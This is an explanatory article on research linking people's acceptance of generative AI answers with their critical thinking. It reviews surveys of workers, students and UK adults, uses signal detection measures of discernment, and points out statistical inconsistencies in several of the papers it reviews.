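# Acceptance of AI output, critical thinking and the value of scepticism

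## What do acceptance, critical thinking and scepticism mean in this research?

Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT, that produces text, code or images on request. Psychologists, education researchers and computer scientists now study how using it affects people's thinking. Several surveys and experiments link readier acceptance of AI answers with less critical thinking, but researchers have counted different things as acceptance and as critical thinking, so how much the link means depends on the definitions used in each study.

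Suppose two students ask a chatbot for the average speed of a car that drives to a town at 40 km/h and returns by the same road at 60 km/h. The chatbot answers 50 km/h, with a tidy line of working. One student copies it down. The other picks a distance, say 120 km each way, sees that the trip takes three hours out and two hours back, divides 240 by 5 and gets 48. (A current chatbot would rarely get this sum wrong, but it is short enough to show the check in full.)

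### Use, trust, confidence and acceptance

Both students used AI, so a survey of AI use alone would show no difference between them. They might also trust it equally. Trust in AI is a general belief that AI is reliable and will help, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities, measured trust with four questions and routine use with a separate set.

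Confidence in AI is narrower than general trust, because it is the belief that AI can do one particular task well. A person who trusts chatbots in general may still doubt them on arithmetic. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who use generative AI at work and measured trust and confidence separately. They measured general trust with a six-item scale, and they asked workers to rate the AI's ability to do each task they described from one to five.

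Acceptance is the act of using an AI answer as given, which neither survey measured. Trust may well make copying more likely, but a high trust score does not show that someone copies answers, since the student who worked out 48 could have a high score too.

Acceptance also doesn't show that a person failed to think. If the chatbot had answered 48, both students would have handed in 48, and a reader couldn't tell from their answers which of them had checked. Lee and colleagues point out that people who reuse AI text without editing it may have judged it carefully first.

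Overreliance is accepting AI output that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting or ignoring output that is right. Some researchers use "overreliance" more loosely. In *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, Lau, Low and colleagues (2026) apply it to any dependence on AI beyond what its accuracy justifies, which can include taking a correct answer at face value. The narrow sense is easier to measure, because an experimenter who knows which answers are wrong can count how many of them people accept.

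### Critical thinking as skill, disposition and activity

Critical thinking means examining claims, evidence, assumptions and alternatives before accepting a conclusion. In *The Nature of Critical Thinking*, the philosopher of education Robert Ennis (2011) defines it more broadly as reasonable, reflective thinking about what to believe or do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Critical Thinking*, the many rival definitions share a core concept of careful thinking directed to a goal. In one of its examples, taken from the American philosopher John Dewey, a man comes home to find his rooms in disorder and suspects a burglary. He then considers that mischievous children may have caused it, and checks whether his valuables are missing.

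A study can measure the man's ability to reason like this (a skill), his tendency to do so without prompting (a disposition), or whether he did it that evening (an activity). A person can easily have one without another. The Center for Assessment (2021), an American organisation that works on educational testing, describes a person who has the skill to judge whether information is true but does not use it. The student who copied 50 km/h may be such a person, and might do the sum without trouble in an exam. So a study that finds less critical activity among AI users has not shown that they are less able to think critically. Years of disuse might weaken the skill, but that claim needs its own evidence.

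Two related terms recur in this research. Need for cognition is the tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking. Metacognition is monitoring and steering one's own thinking, including noticing what one has not understood. A student uses metacognition when she notices that a chatbot's working does not make sense to her and stops to find out why, whatever she then concludes.

The main surveys rest on two different definitions. Lee and colleagues took theirs from the taxonomy of learning objectives that Benjamin Bloom and co-workers published in 1956, partly because its simplicity suits a questionnaire. It has six kinds of cognitive activity:

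- knowledge, or recalling facts and terms
- comprehension, or organising and summarising ideas
- application, or using what one knows on a new problem
- analysis, or breaking information into parts and seeing how they relate
- synthesis, or putting parts together into a new whole
- evaluation, or judging ideas and work against criteria

The workers rated how much effort each activity took with AI compared with doing it without AI. The list is so broad that it includes recall. A worker who asks a chatbot for a date instead of remembering it therefore reports less effort at one component of "critical thinking", though few people would say her reasoning had suffered.

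The other definition, reported in *Critical Thinking* (Facione, 1990), comes from a panel of 46 experts, about half of them philosophers. The American Philosophical Association's committee on pre-college philosophy set out to consult them in 1987. The panel used the Delphi method, in which a director circulates the members' arguments without names, round after round, until they agree or their disagreement is clear. They defined critical thinking as purposeful, self-regulatory judgement, with six core skills: interpretation, analysis, evaluation, inference, explanation and self-regulation. They also listed 19 dispositions of a good critical thinker, including open-mindedness, diligence in seeking information and honesty about one's own biases.

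The panel never agreed on whether those dispositions belong to the meaning of the term. A majority of 61% held that they do, and that someone who has the skills but habitually fails to use them is not a critical thinker. About 30% said the term refers only to a process of judgement. They argued that a sophist, who reasons skilfully in order to deceive, is a critical thinker, just not a good one. This minority would still call our copying student a critical thinker if he habitually leaves his skills unused, but the majority would not.

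In *The development and psychometric validation of a critical thinking disposition scale*, Sosu later reduced the dispositions to two that a questionnaire could measure. Sosu drew questions from published lists of thinking dispositions and gave them to 467 education students. Their answers clustered into critical openness, a willingness to consider other views, and reflective scepticism, the habit of questioning evidence and claims. Choudhuri and colleagues used this scale and attribute the two dispositions to the Delphi panel, although Facione's report contains no such division. They give a good reason for wanting both, which is that openness alone makes people gullible and scepticism alone makes them rigid.

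The reduction leaves out the six skills. Both the student questionnaire and the survey of workers rely on self-reports rather than tests of reasoning. A low score on the questionnaire means that students describe themselves as less open or less questioning, and a low score in the survey means that workers felt a task took less effort.

Lau and colleagues have since built a 13-item scale of critical thinking in AI use. It covers verifying AI output, wanting to learn how the models work and where they fail, and reflecting on the wider consequences of relying on them. Because the scale counts checking as critical thinking, people who accept answers unchecked will score lower almost automatically, and we would learn little from a correlation between unchecked acceptance and low scores.

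### Why accepting answers might reduce thinking

The usual explanation draws on dual-process theory, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman made famous. It divides thinking into a fast, automatic kind (System 1) and a slow, deliberate kind (System 2). Choudhuri and colleagues give the example of 2 + 2, which most people answer without trying, and 17 × 24, which they have to work out. Deliberate thinking is tiring, so people tend to avoid it when they have a plausible answer. The two-system model has critics, and Shaw and Nave (2026), who build on it in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, concede that it is simplistic. But the explanation depends only on the theory's more modest claim that thinking takes effort and people try to limit that effort.

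Fluent writing makes it easier to save mental effort. People can see that a halting, half-finished answer needs more work, whereas a chatbot's prose reads as if someone had already done the work. Lau and colleagues describe fluent language and an authoritative tone as cues that people take as signs of reliability and that make them feel less need to check. In our example, the working for the wrong answer was as neat as it would have been for the right one.

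Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's output over contrary information from elsewhere, including one's own knowledge. A person who has checked a tool fifty times and found it right each time learns that checking rarely finds an error. This is mostly correct, but it makes the person less likely to notice if the fifty-first answer is wrong.

Cognitive offloading is handing part of a mental task to a tool. A student who types 240 ÷ 5 into a calculator has offloaded the division, but she still decided what to divide by what, and why. Shaw and Nave use the term cognitive surrender for adopting an AI answer with little or no scrutiny, so that the person no longer constructs an answer at all. They tested for it in experiments with a chatbot that was sometimes wrong on purpose. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a study of students' work on mathematics problems,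 uses the distinction between offloading and surrender to explain why calculators and spreadsheets did not bring the loss of retained knowledge that it reports for generative AI. Students using calculators still had to do the reasoning themselves, whereas generative AI can do it for them, although they can also use it just for the division.

All this concerns a single answer, whereas the worry about lasting harm concerns repeated use. Lee and colleagues draw on an old argument about automation, which Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony. When machines take over the routine cases, people lose the practice those cases gave them and are then unprepared for the exceptions left to them. Choudhuri and colleagues propose that repetition turns asking the AI into a reflex that comes before deliberate thought. They surveyed people at only one point in time, so they could not observe such a habit forming.

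Another plausible explanation is that people are sensibly saving effort. If a tool is right 99 times in 100 and its mistakes do little harm, checking every answer wastes time that could go to something harder. People with good reason to be confident in the AI would then report less critical thinking about its output. The more worrying account predicts the same correlation, so researchers cannot tell from that survey result which explanation is right.

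But someone who saves effort sensibly checks more when the tool is weak or the stakes are high, while someone who has surrendered judgement accepts bad answers along with good ones. Learners are a special case. A worker may need only the answer, but a teacher sets the speed problem to make students reason, so a student who skips the reasoning avoids the effort the exercise was meant to require.

### Discernment and blanket scepticism

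The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Dewey two examples of thinking that is not critical: accepting an idea as soon as it suggests itself, and continuing to suspend judgement in the light of doubt. Users of AI need discernment, which means accepting right answers more often than wrong ones. Blanket scepticism means doubting right and wrong answers alike.

Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology for studying how people tell a signal from noise, puts numbers on the difference. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to the spotting of inaccurate and unfair AI outputs, and Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, to people's use of AI advice. Let H be the share of right AI answers that a person accepts, and F the share of wrong answers that the person accepts. Then

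d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a percentage into the point on a bell curve below which that percentage of the area lies, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is about 1.28 and z(30%) is about −0.52. The formulas are based on the idea that every answer gives a person some impression of being right, and that the person accepts the answer if this impression is above a certain threshold. Sensitivity, d′, measures how far apart the impressions of right and wrong answers are on average, and is 0 when the person cannot tell them apart. The criterion, c, shows where the threshold is. It is negative when the person generally leans towards accepting answers and positive when they lean towards rejecting them.

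The table compares three learners. Its last two columns show the share of answers each learner handles correctly, by accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one, when the tool is right 80% of the time and when it is right only 20% of the time.

| Learner | Accepts right answers (H) | Accepts wrong answers (F) | d′ | c | Correct decisions, AI right 80% | Correct decisions, AI right 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
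| Accepts nearly everything | 90% | 90% | 0 | −1.28 | 74% | 26% |
| Discerning | 90% | 30% | 1.81 | −0.38 | 86% | 74% |
| Blanket sceptic | 40% | 40% | 0 | 0.25 | 44% | 56% |

The blanket sceptic accepts far fewer errors than the learner who accepts nearly everything, but she is no better at recognising them. Her doubt helps her when the tool is bad but hurts her badly when it is good, because she rejects six out of every ten right answers. An experimenter who showed these learners only wrong answers would miss this, because the sceptic would accept 40% of them and the discerning learner 30%, making the two look similar.

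Calibration, the match between how far a person trusts a source and how often it is right, also does not show whether the person can tell right answers from wrong ones. Someone who accepts 80% of the answers from a tool that is right 80% of the time looks well calibrated, but if she accepts 80% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones, her d′ is 0.

In at least one body of evidence, real people erred on the side of doubt. Berger and colleagues reanalysed ten datasets from studies published between 2019 and 2024, covering more than 41,000 decisions on matters such as skin cancer, deepfakes and fake hotel reviews. When people's own judgement differed from the AI's, they switched to the AI's answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and about 20% of those where it was wrong. With these pooled rates, the formulas give a d′ of roughly 0.4 and a c of roughly 0.6, which means that people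 discerned weakly between right and wrong advice and leaned markedly towards rejecting it. Because the AI was right 77% of the time, this leaning led them to reject a lot of correct advice. For the hotel reviews, a simple text classifier was right in 87% of cases and unaided people in 51%, so people would have done better by taking more of its advice, even if they got no better at spotting its mistakes.

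Chatbot users may not lean the same way. The advice in these datasets came as labels or probabilities, without a chatbot's persuasive prose. The two rates also cover only cases of disagreement, in which people had their own judgement to defend. A student who asks a chatbot before trying the question has not yet formed a judgement.

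## Do workers who are more confident in AI think less critically about its output?

The best-known evidence on chatbot users at work comes from the survey by Lee and colleagues. Workers who rated the AI as better at a particular task were much less likely to say they had thought critically while doing it. But general trust in AI made no detectable difference once the researchers accounted for those task ratings. Most summaries of the survey omit this second result.

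### How the survey worked

Lee and colleagues recruited respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and required them to use generative AI at work at least once a week. They received 333 responses and dropped 14 whose written answers showed little effort, leaving 319. Nearly three quarters of these workers were under 35, and 97% used ChatGPT. The researchers posted the study online in January 2025, according to Undark's *Are We Offloading Critical Thinking to Chatbots?* (2025), so the workers were describing chatbots from 2024 or earlier.

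Each worker described three real tasks they had done with AI. Where possible, the AI had created something in one, supplied information in another and given advice in the third. Lee and colleagues removed vague and duplicate examples and analysed the remaining 936. For each task, they asked whether the worker had done any reflective or critical thinking while doing it. Workers said yes for 555 tasks, or 59%.

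Workers who said they had thought critically could have meant something quite modest. Before answering, they read examples of critical thinking, such as checking the tone of an email or the accuracy of some code. The critical thinking they reported was mostly quality control. One nurse compared a ChatGPT pamphlet for newly diagnosed diabetics with her hospital's guidelines. A teacher noticed that a picture for her talk on hand washing had no soap dispensers, so she changed her prompt. In their written answers, 125 workers described judging the output against clear criteria, such as whether code ran without errors, and 114 described comparing it with outside sources or with what they already knew. Only six described working out their goal before they turned to the AI.

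For each task, workers rated their confidence in the AI's ability to do it, in their own ability to do it without AI, and in their ability to evaluate the AI's output. At the end, they filled in the scale of general trust and answered four questions about how much they reflect on their work.

### Confidence in the AI and in oneself

Lee and colleagues analysed the yes-or-no answers with a mixed-effects logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a yes change with each factor while the others stay the same. The model gives each worker a separate baseline because three answers from one person tend to be alike. This model and six further models of effort had 98 coefficients in total, and with that many, some will look significant by chance. The researchers therefore corrected their p-values with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among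 the significant results.

| Factor | Coefficient | Corrected p-value | Odds of a yes multiply by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the AI (per point) | −0.69 | below 0.001 | 0.50 |
| Confidence in oneself (per point) | 0.26 | 0.026 | 1.30 |
| Confidence in evaluating the output (per point) | 0.31 | 0.046 | 1.36 |
| Tendency to reflect on work (per standard deviation) | 0.52 | below 0.001 | 1.68 |
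| General trust in AI (per standard deviation) | −0.01 | 0.967 | 0.99 |

Odds are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no. The last column is e raised to the power of the coefficient. For confidence in the AI, this is about 0.50, so each extra point on the five-point scale roughly halves the odds that a worker reports critical thinking.

Suppose a worker rates her confidence in the AI at three out of five for summarising reports, and the model estimates a 60% chance that she reports critical thinking. Her odds of reporting it are 60 to 40, or 1.5. If she had rated her confidence at four, the odds would halve to 0.75, a chance of 43%. At five, they would halve again to about 0.38, a chance of 27%. Halving the odds lowers the chance by less when it starts close to 100%. A worker with a 95% chance of reporting critical thinking has odds of 19, and halving them to 9.5 still leaves him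 with a 90% chance.

This example holds every other factor fixed, including the worker's confidence in herself. In practice the ratings may well move together, since a simple task looks easy for both the worker and the AI. If all three of her confidence ratings were a point higher, the coefficients would nearly cancel out (−0.69 + 0.26 + 0.31 = −0.12), and her chance would fall only from 60% to 57%. The model predicts a large drop for workers whose confidence in the AI is high compared with their confidence in their own work and judgement, rather than for confident workers in general.

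The result for confidence in the AI is also firmer than the other two confidence results, whose p-values are close to the usual cut-off of 0.05. Task type, age, gender and the occupation's exposure to automation made no detectable difference. Lee and colleagues say their analysis does not establish causation. An easy task, for instance, could both raise confidence in the AI and leave less to think about.

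### General trust in AI

The coefficient for general trust was practically zero. Microsoft Research, where six of the study's seven authors work, published a summary, *The Future of AI in Knowledge Work* (2025), that reports the results for confidence but not for general trust.

Some journalists made claims that strayed further from the data. Fortune (2025) reported that relying too much on tools such as ChatGPT is associated with weaker critical thinking. 404 Media's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Makes Human Cognition "Atrophied and Unprepared"* said that people who use AI more at work think less critically. Lee and colleagues tested neither claim. Everyone in their sample used AI at least weekly, and none of their statistical models included how much people used it. The quoted words in the 404 Media headline come from the paper's introduction, where the researchers paraphrase Bainbridge's old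 argument about automation.

Workers' confidence in AI for a particular task predicts critical thinking, but their general trust in AI does not. Lee and colleagues suggest that this is because confidence varies from task to task, and the ratings for particular tasks already capture whatever general trust would have explained. For example, a worker might trust chatbots in general but rate her confidence in them at two out of five for questions of local law. That rating is a better guide than her general trust to whether she will check an answer about local law. General trust may still have an indirect effect if it raises people's confidence in AI across many tasks, but a model that holds confidence fixed would not show this.

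That explanation is plausible but incomplete, because general trust did predict reported effort in models that included the same confidence ratings. Workers with more trust reported less effort for four of the six activities. This may be because the trust scale includes questions about whether AI helps people solve many problems and whether they rely on it. Answering yes to these is close to saying that AI saves effort.

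### What "less effort" could mean

The researchers coded the effort ratings for Bloom's six activities from −2 (much less effort with AI) to +2 (much more). The table's first two columns of figures leave out tasks where the worker said the activity was irrelevant. An asterisk marks a coefficient that stayed significant after the correction.

| Activity | Less effort with AI | More effort with AI | Coefficient for confidence in the AI | Coefficient for general trust |
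|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (recall) | 72% | 4% | −0.11* | −0.12* |
| Comprehension | 79% | 5% | −0.13* | −0.08 |
| Application | 69% | 5% | −0.09 | −0.17* |
| Analysis | 72% | 4% | −0.15* | −0.12* |
| Synthesis | 76% | 5% | −0.12* | −0.05 |
| Evaluation | 55% | 16% | −0.23* | −0.24* |

Evaluation is the activity closest to checking an AI's answer, and workers were least likely to say that AI had made it easier. It also had the strongest links with confidence in the AI and with trust, though these links are modest. Moving from the lowest to the highest confidence in the AI is associated with a fall of about 0.9 on the effort scale, less than one step. Workers with more confidence in themselves reported slightly more effort in application and evaluation. Lee and colleagues suggest that these workers steer the AI more actively.

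Lee and colleagues offer four interpretations of "less effort", which does not necessarily mean "less thinking". People may do as much critical thinking as before but find it easier with the AI's support. One worker, for example, had to explain something complicated to a colleague she didn't know, and ChatGPT helped her work out what the message needed by breaking the problem down. People may also hand the critical thinking to the AI, or they may simply do less of it. Or they may confuse the effort of the whole task with the effort of thinking critically about it, so that a worker whose report took ten minutes instead of two hours might tick "less effort" for everything. The researchers noticed this confusion in some answers, often where the worker was happy with the AI's output.

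Workers reported some critical thinking even on tasks where they also reported less effort. Of the 936 tasks, they reported less effort at comprehension for 668 and some critical thinking for 555, so they must have reported both for at least 287.

### Why workers did not check

The workers' written explanations help show why they answered no. The most common explanation, given by 83 of the 319, was that they trusted or relied on the AI for the task. One had asked ChatGPT to make a passage sound professional and was so sure it could that he or she never thought to check. That seems reasonable, but a few workers believed that the AI's information was always true. Others doubted their own ability, for instance to write a legal letter, and accepted the AI's version by default. These last cases fit the regression well, since they combine high confidence in the AI with low self-confidence.

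Many of the other reasons had little to do with trust:

- 55 workers thought the task too trivial, such as a social media post or a summary of a meeting.
- 44 lacked time. One sales representative had to meet a daily quota or risk losing the job.
- 58 had trouble inspecting the output, often because they did not know the subject well enough to tell whether a translation or a calculation was right.
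- 72 had trouble improving the output, even when they could see that something was wrong with it.
- 11 considered checking to be somebody else's job.

These numbers count the people who mentioned a reason in their own words, so they are a poor guide to how common each reason is. But the reasons recur in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026), where members of the American public also cited trust, unimportant tasks and saving time.

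An employer who wanted more checking would have to respond differently to each reason. The sales representative may have had doubts about the AI's text but no time to act on them. Briana Vecchione, a researcher at the non-profit Data & Society, told Undark that people with a deadline might understandably skip critical engagement. A warning that chatbots make mistakes would be little help to them, or to someone who cannot read the language of the translation.

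Skipping the check on a trivial task looks like the sensible saving of effort described earlier. But Lee and colleagues worry, like Bainbridge, that people who save critical thinking for high-stakes tasks will be out of practice. Their survey could not show whether this happens.

High stakes also prompted workers to think critically. The most common motive, given by 116 workers, was to avoid a bad outcome. A pharmacist double-checked a record of her professional training because she might be suspended if it was wrong. A further 74 wanted to improve the quality of their work, while only 13 wanted to learn something. Microsoft Research says that on high-stakes tasks, workers report putting more effort into critical thinking with AI than they would without it. The regressions contain no measure of stakes, so this claim rests on the written answers.

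### From producing work to overseeing it

Lee and colleagues also argue that AI changes which parts of a job require thought. For recall and comprehension, they describe a shift from gathering information to verifying it. In the written answers, 111 workers said AI made it easier to find information, while 56 said it took effort to check whether it was right. A lawyer complained that the AI made up law to support whatever point he was making, so he had to spend time verifying it by hand.

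For application, the work moves from solving a problem to adapting the AI's solution to its setting. One worker found that making generated code match his existing code took more effort than writing it himself would have. For analysis, synthesis and evaluation, the researchers call the new role stewardship. The worker tells the AI what is needed, guides it, judges the result and remains responsible for it. One person using Microsoft's Copilot to study a subject in depth had to keep redirecting it because small inconsistencies grew as the conversation went on.

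The new work seems to take less effort than the work it replaces, although the word "shift" may suggest an even exchange. For every activity, far more workers rated AI as saving effort than as adding it. The written answers were similar. For example, 129 workers said that AI saved effort by drafting things for them, and 48 said that it took effort to keep steering it.

This change makes checking more important. Someone who writes a report herself has to think about its content as she goes, even if she never rereads it. If the AI writes the report, most of her thinking has to happen when she inspects and revises it, and if she skips that step, she may hardly think about the content.

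### A later study of students in the United States and Türkiye

In *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (October 2026), Akgun and Toker reused several of Lee and colleagues' questions with students instead of workers. They surveyed 891 college students, 645 in the United States and 246 in Türkiye, about using generative AI for academic work. They asked almost the same yes-or-no question about critical thinking. They also asked which tactics the students had used, and excluded 26 people whose answers gave no evidence of using any.

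Their approach draws on the theory of transactive memory, which describes how people who work closely together learn who knows what and divide the mental work between them. Akgun and Toker apply this to a student and a chatbot. They tested a path model, which is a chain of regressions in an order that the researchers choose in advance:

- Students who rated their own thinking ability more highly, or who were more confident about working with AI, were more familiar with it (coefficients of 0.43 and 0.14).
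- More familiar students said that they divided and coordinated work with the AI more (0.64), and that they did more to rework its suggestions (0.37).
- Students who did more of either were more likely to report critical thinking (0.23 for dividing the work and 0.18 for reworking).

Confidence had no significant direct link with critical thinking (0.056, p = 0.336), and its indirect link through the chain was tiny (about 0.03). These coefficients are on a different scale from those of Lee and colleagues, so their sizes can't be compared. Some earlier steps in the chain differed between the two countries, but the links with critical thinking did not differ detectably.

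This result doesn't test the main finding of the workers' survey, though it looks like a failure to replicate it. Akgun and Toker merged the three confidence ratings into one score because students who scored high on one tended to score high on the others. They think this happened because they asked about confidence in general, whereas Lee and colleagues asked about particular tasks. Among the workers, though, the ratings had opposing links with critical thinking, which nearly cancelled out when all three ratings rose together. A merged score should therefore show almost no link with critical thinking even if the workers' pattern holds exactly among students. To retest the −0.69, researchers would have to ask about specific tasks and keep the three ratings separate.

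The two studies agree on general trust. Students who trusted the AI's information more were no more or less likely to report critical thinking (a correlation of 0.027, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Lee and colleagues suggest that confidence ratings accounted for the effect of trust in their own data, but that cannot have happened here because this correlation doesn't control for any other factor. General trust may therefore have little to do with whether people say they think critically, at least among students.

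Akgun and Toker conclude that critical thinking depends on how people organise their work with AI, and that confidence and familiarity affect it only by influencing how they do this. Their evidence that reworking matters is weaker than it looks. One of the three statements used to measure reworking is about considering approaches beyond the AI's first suggestion, which is close to a description of critical thinking, so we would expect the two to be related.

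Less predictably, students who said that the AI's first draft shaped the direction of their final work were slightly more likely to report critical thinking (a correlation of 0.098). They also tended to rework the AI's suggestions more (0.62). Akgun and Toker interpret both answers as reflecting how intensely a student engages with the draft. If they are right, a student can let the AI set the direction of an essay and still examine closely what it wrote.

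## Do students and the wider public show the same pattern?

Students who use generative AI more tend to describe themselves as less reflective and less critical, and a survey of adults in the United Kingdom found a similar pattern. But these surveys mostly measured how much people use AI and their general habits, whereas Lee and colleagues asked workers about their confidence in AI for a particular task and their thinking during that task. The results therefore do not replicate the finding from the workers' survey. Researchers who asked how students use AI, rather than how much, got more favourable results, as did those who pooled classroom trials.

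### Science and engineering students in North America

Choudhuri and colleagues surveyed students between April and June 2025, when students were using tools such as ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot. Teachers passed the survey on to their classes, and 392 students responded. The researchers dropped 93 for leaving the survey unfinished, answering in a suspicious pattern or failing an attention check, which left 299.

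The students rated how far they agreed with statements about their habits in coursework. Choudhuri and colleagues scored three habits:

- reflection, or noticing what one has not understood and working on it
- need for understanding, or wanting to know why something works and not only that it does
- critical thinking, which they measured with Sosu's scale of openness and scepticism

A car that drives out at 40 km/h and back at 60 averages 48 km/h. A reflective student notices that she can't explain why the average isn't 50. A student with a strong need for understanding is still bothered by this after her teacher tells her the answer.

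The researchers then fitted a path model, the same kind of chain of regressions that Akgun and Toker used, running from trust in AI to routine use to the three habits. Each path's coefficient is the expected change in the later item, in standard deviations, when the earlier one rises by one standard deviation. The coefficient from trust to use was 0.64. Those from use were −0.66 to reflection, −0.21 to need for understanding and −0.41 to critical thinking.

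A student whose AI use is one standard deviation above average uses AI more than about 84% of other students do. The model predicts that her critical thinking score will be 0.41 standard deviations below average, which is higher than about 34% of students' scores. The model accounts for only 19% of the differences between students in critical thinking, so individual scores vary widely around such predictions.

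The indirect link between trust and critical thinking is the product of the paths that connect them. A student one standard deviation above average in trust should be 0.64 above average in use, and each unit of use goes with a drop of 0.41 in critical thinking, so the indirect link is 0.64 × −0.41, or about −0.26. The table compares this calculation with the indirect links that Choudhuri and colleagues report.

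| Habit | Path from use | 95% interval as printed | 0.64 × path from use | Indirect link from trust, as reported | 95% interval as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | −0.66 | −0.76 to −0.55 | −0.42 | −0.39 | −0.54 to −0.45 |
| Need for understanding | −0.21 | 0.09 to 0.34 | −0.13 | −0.13 | 0.07 to 0.20 |
| Critical thinking | −0.41 | −0.46 to −0.38 | −0.26 | −0.26 | −0.32 to −0.21 |

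Two of the intervals for need for understanding have the wrong sign. The researchers calculated their intervals by drawing 5,000 random samples from their own data and rerunning the model on each, so every interval should contain its estimate. As printed, these two would mean that heavier users want to understand more, not less. Someone most likely dropped the minus signs, since an interval from −0.34 to −0.09 would be centred almost exactly on the estimate of −0.21. When Choudhuri and colleagues sorted the students into four equal groups by use, the median score for need for understanding also fell from each group to the next heavier-using group, as it did for the other two habits.

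The interval for the indirect link with reflection excludes both the reported −0.39 and the calculated −0.42, which a missing minus sign can't explain. The model also supposedly accounts for 65% of the differences in reflection, although a path of −0.66 alone would account for only about 44% (0.66 squared). The figures for critical thinking are much more consistent with each other. Reflection probably has the strongest link with AI use, but the exact size of that link is doubtful.

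The three habits are also less closely related than the researchers' term for all of them, "cognitive engagement", suggests. To check that their scales measured different things, the researchers used an index that works roughly like a correlation without its sign. The index was 0.07 between need for understanding and critical thinking, so knowing how much a student wants to understand barely helps predict how critical she considers herself.

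### What trust adds to use

Choudhuri and colleagues conclude that trust affects the three habits only through use. Trusting students use AI more, and students who use it more report weaker habits. Among both heavy and light users, however, the more trusting half reported lower scores than the less trusting half. This seems to conflict with their conclusion, which implies that trust should make no difference among students who use AI equally. But "heavy users" were everyone above the median, so the more trusting ones may have been the heaviest users.

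This result appears to conflict with the surveys by Lee and colleagues and by Akgun and Toker, in which general trust made no detectable difference. All three could be right, because those two surveys covered thinking while working with AI, and this one covered coursework generally. A student might check a chatbot's answers carefully and still consider herself less inclined than her classmates to question what she reads in a textbook. How much people use AI could matter too, since neither of the other surveys included it in the analysis of trust.

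### Which students used AI most

Choudhuri and colleagues expected AI to affect some students more than others, and measured three traits: enjoyment of technology for its own sake, willingness to take risks with it, and confidence in using computers. Engineering schools tend to value all three. Students who scored higher on each trait used AI more and reported less reflection, less need for understanding and less critical thinking.

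The indirect links from these traits through use are small, between −0.05 and −0.17. Their direction is easier to believe than their size, because the multiplication rule casts doubt on some of them. Use is linked about three times as strongly with reflection as with need for understanding (0.66 against 0.21), so each trait's indirect link with reflection should also be about three times as large. For enjoyment of technology, however, the two reported figures are nearly equal, at −0.11 and −0.12.

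Choudhuri and colleagues describe confident students as particularly prone to disengage when they use AI routinely. Their model supports the narrower claim that these students use AI more and that people who use it more report weaker habits. To show that confident students are more vulnerable, the researchers would have to find that the same amount of use goes with a larger drop in these habits for them than for nervous students, which they did not test.

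The researchers compared students in earlier and later years of study, and students with less and more experience of generative AI, and found no significant difference in any of the paths. Heavy use went with weaker habits whether or not students were new to AI. With only 299 students to divide into groups, the researchers could have missed a modest difference, but the result doesn't support the hope that students will grow out of careless use as they get to know the tools.

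### Adults in the United Kingdom

For *AI Tools in Society*, Gerlich (2025) surveyed a larger group of 666 people in the United Kingdom and interviewed 50 of them. Gerlich submitted the paper in October 2024, so the answers concern the tools of 2024 or earlier. Gerlich recruited through social media, and the sample was far from a cross-section of the public, as 48% had a doctorate and 22% were in top management.

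The survey's question about how often people use AI gave virtual assistants and recommendation algorithms as examples, so someone who follows a streaming service's suggestions could count as a frequent user without having opened ChatGPT. To measure cognitive offloading, Gerlich asked how often people use search engines, how often they use their phones to remember things, and how likely they are to look up an answer instead of working it out.

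People rated their own critical thinking on eight questions, such as how often they evaluate their sources, how often they reflect on their own biases and how confident they are that they can spot fake news. Gerlich presents the scores as based partly on the Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment, a test in which people solve reasoning problems, but the published questionnaire contains no such problems. People who wrongly believe they think critically would therefore score well.

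Gerlich found that people who used AI more also offloaded more of their thinking and rated themselves lower on critical thinking. The strength of these links is unclear because two tables in the paper give different correlations for the same pairs of variables.

| Pair | Correlation in the first table | Correlation in the second table |
|---|---|---|
| AI use and critical thinking | −0.49 | −0.68 |
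| AI use and offloading | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Offloading and critical thinking | −0.48 | −0.75 |

The gap matters because squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which is 24% for −0.49 and 46% for −0.68. The −0.49 figure matches the correlation Gerlich reports elsewhere between AI use and a single question about how often people evaluate sources. Perhaps the first table uses single questions and the second uses whole scales, but Gerlich does not explain the difference.

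As in the student survey, Gerlich split the link between AI use and critical thinking into parts. Of a total of −0.42, −0.25 ran through offloading, measured as a general habit of relying on search engines and phones, and −0.17 did not. About 60% of the link therefore went together with that general habit, so the result does not show that chatbots in particular make people less critical.

General trust in AI again made no significant difference in a regression with several factors (0.10, p = 0.267). This would be a third null result for trust, but the regression is hard to interpret. People who relied on AI more for decisions came out as more critical (1.05) and those who spent more time on activities such as reading and debating as less critical (−0.36), although the simple correlation for those activities was positive (0.35). Signs often flip like this when the factors in a regression overlap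 heavily, and then the separate coefficients mean little.

In September 2025, *Correction* (Gerlich, 2025) replaced a table that had duplicated another one and stated that the conclusions were unaffected. The new table covers how much people engage in activities that require deep thinking, yet its figures for education, gender and the leftover variation match those in the table for critical thinking scores, apart from rounding. Two different outcomes would not produce identical figures, so at least one of the tables is wrong. Gerlich also cites the critical thinking table as evidence that scores differ with AI use, but that table has no row for AI use. The correction did not address the two sets of correlations.

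Gerlich's participants probably did show the same pattern, since the link between AI use and critical thinking is negative in every version of the correlations. It's unclear how strong the link is or how much of it would remain after a proper adjustment for age and education. Younger people used AI more and scored lower on critical thinking, as did less educated people (education correlated −0.34 with AI use and 0.34 with critical thinking).

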